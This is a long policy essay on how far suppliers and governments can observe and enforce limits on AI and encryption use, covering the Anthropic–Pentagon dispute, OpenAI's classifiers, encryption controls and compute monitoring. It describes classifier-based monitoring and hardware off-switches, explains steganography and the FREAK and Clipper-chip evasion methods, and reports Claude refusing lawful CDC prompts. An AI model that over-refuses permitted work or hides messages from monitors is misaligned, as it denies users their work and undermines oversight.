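A supplier could also sue a customer who breaks its terms, but Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that it would win. A software licence normally rests on copyright, which lets the owner forbid copying or allow it on conditions. But a model's weights are numbers that a training program calculated, and copyright probably protects neither the weights nor the text that the model produces, so the supplier would have little to license.

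The company could sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law overrides some contract claims, and some American courts will not enforce a promise not to copy material that copyright does not protect. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so it would not bind a stranger who uses model output that a user posted online.

Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended accounts, but that none had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. Almost all licences for open-weight image generators prohibited sexual images of people who had not consented, but many users made such images anyway. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of some websites involved, but no developer did. Henderson and Lemley would rather have statutes define which uses are harmful, because companies also use their terms to hold back competitors, and strict terms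 can discourage honest research.

Henderson and Lemley's argument is weaker for some terms than for others, and they expect bans on harmful uses to fare better than bans on competing with the developer. American courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that limited the use of a telephone directory on disc, although it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. There is also less reason for copyright law to override a promise not to track people with a model, because that promise is not about copying.

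Developers have also begun to sue. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen customer keys to make harmful images with its hosted AI service. Microsoft relied on anti-hacking law and other statutes, so the case did not test terms of use alone.

A company that hosts its model can close a user's account without going to court, regardless of who owns the weights. The legal doubts therefore matter most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot cut off a user's access.

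Terms of use also matter less when the customer is a government, because a lawsuit would achieve little even if the contract were valid. A supplier that sues the United States for breach of contract can usually recover money for its own losses, but it can't get an order making the government keep its promise. If an agency breaks the terms by using a model to watch citizens, the supplier has almost no losses to recover, because the harm falls on the citizens.

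### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, reportedly began using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, in 2022 to store intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources said the unit had turned to Microsoft because its own computers could not hold a whole population's calls (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*).

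Microsoft could have switched the service off at any time, but it had promised not to look at what its customers stored. In May 2025, after an internal review, it said that, based on everything it knew at the time, it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian published a joint investigation with the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine into the stored calls. Microsoft opened another review, and on 25 September it announced that it had cut off some of the unit's services.

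In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had never opened the customer's files. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The evidence they found about storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services supported parts of the Guardian's report. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

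Business records can show the size of an operation but rarely its purpose. The Guardian reported that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. That is far more than any office needs for paperwork, and enough to store about 400 million hours of calls at the data rate of an ordinary digital phone line, but an army could also fill it with drone video. The storage bills presumably existed in May too, so the Guardian's report probably mattered because it gave the reviewers a reason to suspect those particular bills.

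Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, and continued to protect Israel against cyberattacks. There is little evidence on whether the surveillance stopped. Military officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit had expected the cut-off, backed up its data and lost no operational capability. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the calls to Amazon's cloud, but neither Amazon nor the military confirmed this.

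The officials had a reason to play down the loss. Still, the unit had gone to Microsoft because it lacked the computers, so if the work continued on the same scale, it probably moved to another company's machines. The unit had time to copy the data, since seven weeks passed between the Guardian's report and the cut-off.

Berger warns that if suppliers often cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones. If an agency built its own data centres, no supplier could see what it did there. He also asks how far a supplier's responsibility goes, since intelligence officers use Word and Excel too.

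### What Anthropic could see

In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic had a dispute with the US Department of Defense over restrictions on the use of its model, Claude. The Department used a special version of Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had almost no way to check whether the Department complied.

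The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called these terms "a purely contractual limit" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Department or one of its contractors, it could not read the Department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the program could not block anything.

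Anthropic could therefore learn of a breach only from other people. An Anthropic executive once questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that press reports in the court record named the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured the Department that the company had no objection. The Department still listed the episode among its reasons for distrusting Anthropic, although a supplier that can't observe its customer has to ask questions.

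A developer can also train a model to refuse forbidden requests, which requires no monitoring. But such a model can also refuse lawful users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. A model trained to refuse surveillance would make similar mistakes, because it usually has no information beyond the request and the attached files.

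From autumn 2025 the Department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It argued that existing law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The following week Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a company from certain defence work.

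Both sides had reasons to fight hard over the terms, even though Anthropic could not check whether they were followed. Contractors that supplied Claude had also agreed to the terms, and their lawyers would probably have tried to comply. An analyst ordered to break them could have cited a written rule. Hegseth also objected on principle, accusing Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations.

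### OpenAI's claim that it could check

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) accepts "all lawful purposes" but sets limits, including bans on mass domestic surveillance and on using its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI argued that it could enforce these limits better than Anthropic. Its models would run only in the cloud, and it would operate its own classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests or answers. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work with the government's users. The company wrote that it could "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater".

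OpenAI was certainly better placed than Anthropic, because the Department's requests would pass through software that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI's claim is most convincing for weapons that must work without a radio link, because they need a model on board and OpenAI can refuse to supply one without guessing anyone's purpose.

A model in the cloud could still choose targets for a drone that has a working link to it. The contract forbids this only where law, regulation or the Department's policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Department to those rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Department can't weaken the limit by rewriting its policy. But the existing policy does not ban autonomous weapons outright.

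Surveillance is harder to recognise. An analyst might upload location records from 10,000 phones and ask which phones were near one another overnight. A classifier could detect that the coordinates are in Ohio, but not whether the analyst was tracing a foreign spy ring with a court's approval or listing people who had been to a protest. That depends on where the records came from and what the analyst does with the answer, and the request doesn't have to include either. Like the identity-card office, the analyst could also ask the model only for a sorting program and run it on the Department's own computers.

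If the model does the work itself, however, large-scale surveillance takes many requests, which gives OpenAI more chances to notice it. Suppose the Department's users send a million requests a day, 100 of them for a forbidden programme, and a classifier flags 90 per cent of those 100 and 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 requests a day, only 90 of them correctly. If cleared staff examined 200 flagged requests a day at random, they would see about two forbidden ones, or more than 50 in a month. Even if they recognised only one in ten of these as surveillance, they would probably discover the programme within weeks.

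These staff would need permission to read requests about classified work and to report what they found. OpenAI's account does not explain what the classifiers record, who reads the results or whether anyone outside the company has tested them.

Someone would also have to decide whether a suspicious use broke the contract. The original clause in OpenAI's contract forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied this ban to a list of existing laws. American agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant and consider this lawful, so the clause might have let the Department analyse such data in bulk. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. The Department also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services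 without a new agreement.

The amendment closed a large gap, but it covers only intentional surveillance. An agency that collects Americans' messages while watching a foreigner can say the collection was incidental, and a classifier can detect an American's name more easily than an official's intention. The published clauses also don't specify who would settle a disagreement. The Department's lawyers would probably decide first, and OpenAI would then have to persuade them, accept their view or end the contract.

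### Whether a supplier would end the contract

OpenAI says that it could terminate the agreement if the government broke it, but that it does not expect this to happen. Microsoft's decision shows that a large supplier will sometimes cut off a military customer. But that customer was foreign, and an American company would risk much more by cutting off the Pentagon.

Anthropic's agreement with the Department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told the court that the government's measures could reduce its revenue in 2026 alone by several billion dollars. It had a reason to estimate high, since it was asking the court for protection, but even a far smaller loss could exceed the value of the contract. Anthropic faced these losses for refusing to sign a new term. It had not cut off the service, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.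 A supplier that accused the Department of a breach and ended the service could reasonably expect at least as harsh a response.

Termination would also hurt the Department, which gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. But the Department could switch to a rival, as the identity-card office could. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. The threat of termination would be stronger if every leading developer insisted on the same limits, because the Department could not escape them by changing supplier. OpenAI says it asked the Department to offer its terms to all AI companies, but the limits would bind the Department only if it agreed to them.

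### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one of the designations, which was made under a statute covering the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that the statute was aimed at hidden acts, and that a company does not become a saboteur by openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

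Anthropic's lack of access helped its case. The government had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. When the evidence showed that Anthropic could not do this, the government argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. Lin pointed out that the Department tests each new version and decides whether to install it. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Department could still choose another supplier.

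On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court applied a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly, covering manipulation of a product by "any person" to deny its function. Bot Mutiny quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He answered the point about access by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department can't keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deceptive acts and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

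The two rulings can both stand because the statutes define the risk differently, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. Anthropic is therefore still excluded from the Department's supply chain, and contractors may not use its models on defence contracts, as the news site MeriTalk explained after an earlier ruling. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic. The judges disagreed about why the government had acted, with Lin finding that it was retaliating against Anthropic's speech and the appeals court finding that it was responding to the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

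On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Supporters of a rehearing include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians, as Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports. The case was still pending in November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

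### Separating inspection from control

If the appeals court's ruling stands, suppliers will have less reason to police a military customer. The court read the law to mean that a supplier can be a security risk because it is able to change or withhold its product, even if its intentions are good. OpenAI runs its own models and classifiers, so it has more of this ability than Anthropic had. The Department has not designated OpenAI a risk, presumably because OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause. But a supplier that blocked the Department's requests because they breached its terms could be designated a risk, as Anthropic was.

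The Department's concern has some merit. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, supported the government in the appeal. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger an operation even if the vendor intends no sabotage. Soldiers who rely on a model during a battle can't wait while a company decides whether their request breaks its terms.

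An outside inspector could check how the Department uses a model without the power to interrupt it. The monitoring program on the Department's version of Claude already recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not read. The Department's inspector general or cleared staff from a congressional committee could read those scores and a sample of the prompts, then report any breach after the operation. The contract could also let the inspector decide what counts as surveillance, so that neither the supplier nor the Department would judge its own case. But the inspector would need protection from the people under inspection. Trump dismissed the Department's inspector general in January 2025.

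## Encryption and rules on supply when use is invisible

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Governments have tried for decades to keep strong encryption away from foreign spies and criminals, but they can seldom tell from a message whether its sender has broken a rule. They have therefore relied mostly on upstream control, which regulates an earlier, more visible step, such as making or selling a product, instead of its use.

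### Why forbidden encryption is hard to spot

Suppose a country requires a licence for encryption, and a smuggler without one sends his partner the time and place of a delivery. Good encryption turns the message into numbers that look random, so police who copy it from the network can't read it. The encrypted message also looks much like the data a bank's customer sends when she checks her balance. Such data is common, since well over 90% of the web pages people open in Google's Chrome browser arrive over an encrypted connection. The police may see every message, but they can hardly tell the smuggler's from the lawful ones.

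The smuggler can also hide his message inside other data. A digital photograph stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. Nobody can see the difference between 200 and 201, so he can use the last binary digit of each number to carry his text. A photograph with 12 million pixels has 36 million such digits, enough for several novels. Statistical tests can expose a completely filled picture, but a message giving a time and a place needs only a few hundred digits and is harder to detect.

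Outsiders who can't read an encrypted message can still see some of the activity around it. The phone company can see which service a phone connects to and when. The app store can see who downloaded an app, and the provider that runs the app's servers and the seller of the phone may also have records. A smuggler who copies an encryption program from a friend avoids the app store and the provider.

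### American export controls

In the early 1990s Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States, but the law classed encryption as a munition. Even someone who offered free encryption software for download needed an arms control licence, as the computer scientist Matt Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

In practice, companies got permission to export only weak products. The usual limit for the key that scrambles a message was 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 computers to find a 40-bit key from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days. Keys for RSA, a method two computers can use to agree on a message key, had a separate limit of 512 bits.

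The controls affected ordinary products. Blaze writes that the threat of losing foreign sales discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their products and standards, even as people increasingly saw the need for it. This mattered because most people used whatever encryption came with their software.

Anyone outside the United States who wanted strong encryption could still get it. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Attack of the week* (2015) that foreign users could easily get past the location checks on browser downloads or use free code written abroad. The American company RSA Security hired foreign developers because it was easier to import strong encryption than to export it. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United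 States.

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. The export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters later printed the program in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned thousands of pages back into a computer.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the rules unlawfully restrained speech. The court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before they heard it. Companies could then export most consumer products with keys of any length after a single review. Lawsuits like his were only one cause of the change,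 since American companies had also complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors.

### Weak keys that outlasted the rule

When a browser opens a secure page, it sends the website a list of the encryption methods it can use, and the website picks one. American websites had to support the weak export methods so that foreign browsers could connect, and many operators never switched those methods off.

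In March 2015 researchers published FREAK, an attack that exploited websites' continued support for export-grade RSA. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as the wifi in a café, alters the browser's opening request so that it asks for export-grade RSA. The website replies with a 512-bit key. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted this key although they had not asked for it. The attacker then works out the secret key and can read or change everything that follows. According to Green, working out the key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing power. Many servers kept the same weak key until they restarted, so an attacker could use the result against many visitors.

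Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that, on 3 March 2015, 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted the weak keys. Among the million most popular sites, the share was 9.6 per cent. By about 10 March, the share had fallen to 6.5 per cent for all trusted servers, but only to 8.5 per cent for the popular sites. Green notes that most of the exposed servers seemed to belong to companies such as Akamai, which deliver web pages for many other sites. A few large suppliers could therefore fix most of the problem quickly, while thousands of separate site owners were slower.

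Logjam followed two months later and exploited a flaw in the shared rules for secure connections instead of a bug in particular browsers. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues report that 8.4 per cent of secure sites among the million most popular still accepted export-grade keys for Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. Most of these sites relied on the same published number. After a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

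These figures are counts of servers that an attacker could have exploited, and nobody knows how many people were attacked. Careless maintenance was partly to blame, because the rule had been gone for fifteen years. But the weak methods existed only because of the export rules, and those methods endangered Americans too. The National Security Agency (NSA) had wanted the weak keys, and the researchers demonstrated FREAK on its public website.

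### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the American telephone company AT&T announced a device that encrypted phone calls. Officials feared that criminals would use it, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it. The chip, announced in 1993, used strong encryption, but the government would hold a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. Companies would be free to export products that contained the chip.

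At the start of each call, the chip sent a 128-bit block containing its serial number and the key for that call, which was encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a warrant would record the block, read the serial number and ask each of two agencies for half of the chip's key. With both halves, they could decrypt the key for the call and listen.

A chip would not decrypt anything until it received a valid block from the other end. But it had no copy of the other chip's key, so it could only test a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data. Blaze, who then worked for AT&T, realised that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,536 attempts, the number of possible 16-bit values. The other chip would then accept the call, but police who unlocked the block would find nothing useful. Frankel and Yung described further attacks in *Escrow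 Encryption Systems Visited*.

Only AT&T ever made a full product with the system, priced at more than $1,000. The Department of Justice was the only significant buyer, and by 1996 the chip had failed. Few customers wanted to pay extra for a phone that the government had promised it could tap, and free software was becoming a good substitute. These reasons probably mattered more than the flaw. A criminal could also have scrambled his words with another device before they reached the chip.

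The government got one thing it wanted when AT&T recalled its original device, which had no escrow, and the device soon disappeared from the market. Officials had to persuade only one company to achieve this, but they could not persuade everyone able to write encryption software.

### Licences to use encryption

France controlled encryption at home as well as for export. A 1990 law required permission from the prime minister's office to use encryption for secrecy. In 1996 parliament added an exception for people who left their keys with an approved organisation. Nobody measured how many people used PGP without permission. But in January 1999 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, said the rules greatly restricted encryption in France without helping the authorities to fight crime effectively. His government soon allowed keys of up to 128 bits without permission, and parliament lifted the remaining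 restrictions on use in 2004. Jospin's judgement suggests law-abiding businesses obeyed and criminals did not, though he offered no figures.

In Russia, a 1995 presidential decree banned the use of encryption without a licence. Tens of millions of Russians have since used encrypted websites and messaging apps, and the authorities have not seriously tried to license them. They have put pressure on providers instead. In April 2018 the state tried to block the messaging app Telegram for refusing to hand over encryption keys. The regulator blocked millions of internet addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, which disrupted unrelated businesses, but most Russians could still use Telegram. Some officials kept using it, and the regulator lifted the ban in 2020. In 2025 Russia tried again by restricting calls on Telegram and WhatsApp and making phone sellers install a state-backed app called Max.

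In 1999 China banned the use of encryption products that the state had not approved. Foreign companies protested that this would cover almost every phone and computer. Within months officials said the rule covered only products whose main purpose was encryption, so it never applied to most of the encryption people used. China has had more success controlling suppliers. On government orders, Apple removed many tools for bypassing internet blocks from its Chinese app store in 2017, and removed WhatsApp and Signal in 2024. Telecoms and internet companies must also help the authorities decrypt data, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

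No reliable counts exist of how many people broke these rules, because use was hard to detect, which also made the rules hard to enforce. The companies' behaviour is easier to see. Apple had a large business to lose in China and complied with the rules there, but Telegram, which had little in Russia that the state could seize, did not comply.

### Britain's order to Apple

Apple can normally open much of what its customers store in iCloud, its online storage service, if a court requires it. In 2022 it introduced an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, that keeps the encryption keys only on the customer's own devices, so Apple can't read the files.

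British law lets the government give a company a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to provide access. The company may not reveal the notice. In February 2025 the press reported that Apple had received one, and Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026).

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026. This account comes from the tribunal's judges in the case (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

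The government refused throughout to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected its argument that confirming this would harm national security, and stated that Apple had been given a notice. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, adds that the judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful. They expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports, citing Apple's support page, that customers outside Britain could still turn on the setting in late November.

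The order changed what Apple offers in Britain, but it is less clear how much it helped the police. With a warrant, they could already get the uploaded files of a criminal who had left his settings alone. A criminal who would have turned on Advanced Data Protection cares about secrecy, and he can still encrypt his files with another program before uploading them. Some people won't bother, so the police probably gain something. The government could also argue that the order protects its future access, because Apple might otherwise have turned the setting on for everyone.

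### Scanning messages in the European Union

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services to look for child sexual abuse material, even in end-to-end encrypted messages. Only the sender and recipient can read these messages, so the app would have to check each picture on the user's phone before encrypting it, a method called client-side scanning.

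Four years later the EU has not agreed on a permanent law. A temporary law lets providers scan messages voluntarily until April 2028, but it does not cover end-to-end encrypted apps (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan messages.

*Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes the main dispute as whether services may scan all their users voluntarily or must scan only suspects. The member states favour voluntary scanning, and the European Parliament favours orders against suspects. By June, negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from the law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*.

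That agreement now looks less secure. In a document leaked on 1 December 2026, Ireland, which chairs the member states' talks, proposes removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the German Bar Association warns this could allow client-side scanning. Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). The negotiators hope to finish on 8 December.

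### Phone networks that served criminals

Police have had their clearest successes against small companies whose customers were largely criminals. EncroChat, which had around 60,000 users, sold modified phones that could exchange encrypted messages only with each other. It charged British customers about £1,500 for six months. French police traced its servers to a data centre in Roubaix. In spring 2020 they used the servers to send the phones software that copied messages from the handsets, so they did not have to break the encryption.

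Europol, the EU's police agency, said in 2023 that the operation had led to 6,558 arrests and the seizure or freezing of almost €900 million. The ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on evidence from hacked phones came out of this operation.

Many EncroChat users moved to a rival, Sky ECC, which had about 170,000 users. By early 2021, Belgian, Dutch and French police were reading the messages of about 70,000 of these users, and that March they raided hundreds of addresses. Some customers then switched to Anom, a third service secretly run by the FBI, and the number of active Anom users roughly tripled.

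These networks were unusually easy targets because each had one supplier, its own servers and a chain of dealers. Their expensive phones, which could do little except send secret messages, also aroused suspicion. Police action against the networks did not make ordinary WhatsApp users less secure. It gave the police a lot of evidence but not lasting control. Europol said in 2024 that its operations had fragmented the market and that criminals were turning to smaller and custom-built services.

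### Careless offenders and determined ones

Police and cryptographers disagree about what rules on providers achieve. The British government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a suspect's home or car, and should be able to do the same online. According to Martin, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wrote in 2018 that criminals would not simply leave a service once they knew the police could read it.

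Data on reports of child abuse material support the case for rules on supply. American companies and the public sent 36.2 million reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2023. Most came from Meta, whose Messenger app did not yet encrypt messages end to end by default. Free encrypted apps had been available for years, but many people still sent illegal images through a service that scanned for them. Meta turned on default encryption that December, and the total fell to 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a change in how companies group reports, but after adjusting for that, the centre still counted only about 29 million incidents. Default encryption probably explains some of the remaining fall.

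Cryptographers reply that the most dangerous offenders will escape such rules and everyone else will be less safe. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 encryption products, about two thirds of them from outside the United States, so no single country's rules could reach them all. Others can also try to exploit any means of access created for the police. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into US phone companies and reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Federal security officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging.

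Suppose an app has 10 million users, 1,000 of whom are serious offenders. With a built-in means of access, police can read the messages of 800 offenders, and the other 200 switch to something else. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a thief steals the means of access and reads everyone's messages, the expected number of users exposed is 100,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected number is 1,000. Supporters and opponents of built-in access disagree partly because nobody knows how likely such a theft is.

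They also focus on different offenders. The 800 matter most to a detective who needs evidence of common crimes. But the plotters of a single well-organised terrorist attack may well be among the 200, so a rule that reaches four offenders in five could still fail to stop the attack.

### From encryption to AI models

Supply controls worked best when a few companies made encryption equipment and outsiders could not easily copy it. Green thinks export controls may have made some sense when encryption meant bulky hardware, but none once it became software. A copied program worked as well as the original. In the 1990s, campaigners printed a working version of RSA on T-shirts in a few lines of code. After the shift to software, the rules mainly affected companies that wanted to sell openly and customers who accepted what those companies offered.

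Like encryption software, an open-weight AI model is a file that people can copy and run in private, but a large model needs much more hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. It fits on a cheap disk, but holding it in memory to run it takes 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and very few manufacturers make them, whereas PGP ran on a home computer in 1991. A government that has lost control of a model's file may therefore still be able to limit who runs it.

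This advantage shrinks as developers make models smaller. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts the requirement to 7 chips. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters takes 5 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. A capability that needs a data centre today may be as hard to contain as PGP once a small model has it.

Rules on popular services may also restrain fewer people in AI than in messaging, because people can switch to another AI model on their own. Someone who leaves WhatsApp has to persuade his friends to join him, which is a good reason to stay even if the police might read his messages.

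Restrictions on AI would share only some of the side effects of the encryption rules. Website operators kept supporting weak export keys because two computers need a shared encryption method to communicate. AI models don't depend on one another in this way, so restricting one would be less likely to weaken the others. But if a government made AI suppliers keep every request for inspectors to read, the records would attract the same kind of thieves who broke into the wiretap systems.

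## Where the training and use of frontier AI can be observed

Frontier AI models, the most capable at any given time, take a huge amount of equipment to train and much less to run. Outsiders can therefore observe a model most easily while its developer is training it. After that, what they can see depends mostly on whose computers run it.

### Computing power as evidence of training

Developers make a model from data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to track. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern because it can be detected and measured, and people can be denied access to it.

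Computing power is detectable because a large training run needs so much equipment. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes. A data centre for such clusters can cost billions of dollars, and its owner needs building permits and a large power supply. Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access, and two people can't use the same capacity at once. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and know how many operations each can perform per second.

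Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Governments can therefore restrict the supply of chips by regulating a handful of firms, as the United States does with its export controls.

Finding a data centre is easier than finding out what happens inside it. A power company can see how much electricity the building uses, and an infrared camera can pick up its heat, but climate simulations also use a lot of power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published estimate of how often people monitoring power use would mistake other work for AI training. An owner could also hide the machines underground or inside a factory, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

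A cloud company that rents out chips knows much more. It records who rented which chips and for how long for billing, and it can measure the chips' power use and network traffic. Ansari describes programs that used such measurements to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested these programs on customers who try to disguise their work. Cloud companies also can't monitor developers that use their own chips.

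Even complete records would show only how much computing a developer used, and a regulator would still have to test the model to learn what it can do. These records are therefore most useful for deciding which developers to inspect.

### Which hardware checks are ready

Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware by how close they are to use.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, visits by inspectors, export controls |
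| Needs engineering work | Identity checks on cloud customers, a register of chips, software that locates a chip |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Large training runs that start only if several parties approve them cryptographically |

To locate a chip, a server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and several servers together can narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

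Counting operations on the chip itself is harder. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and software can access them too easily for an inspector to trust them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

The methods that are ready now mostly suit a government regulating companies at home. Rival countries checking each other's compliance with a treaty would need inspections and the methods that still require research. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, so secret or commercial projects may be further along. But in April 2026 Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain relied on developers' own figures for how much computing they had used, and had no independent technical way to verify them.

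### How a compute threshold loses its hold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, because it presumes that such models pose a systemic risk. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation.

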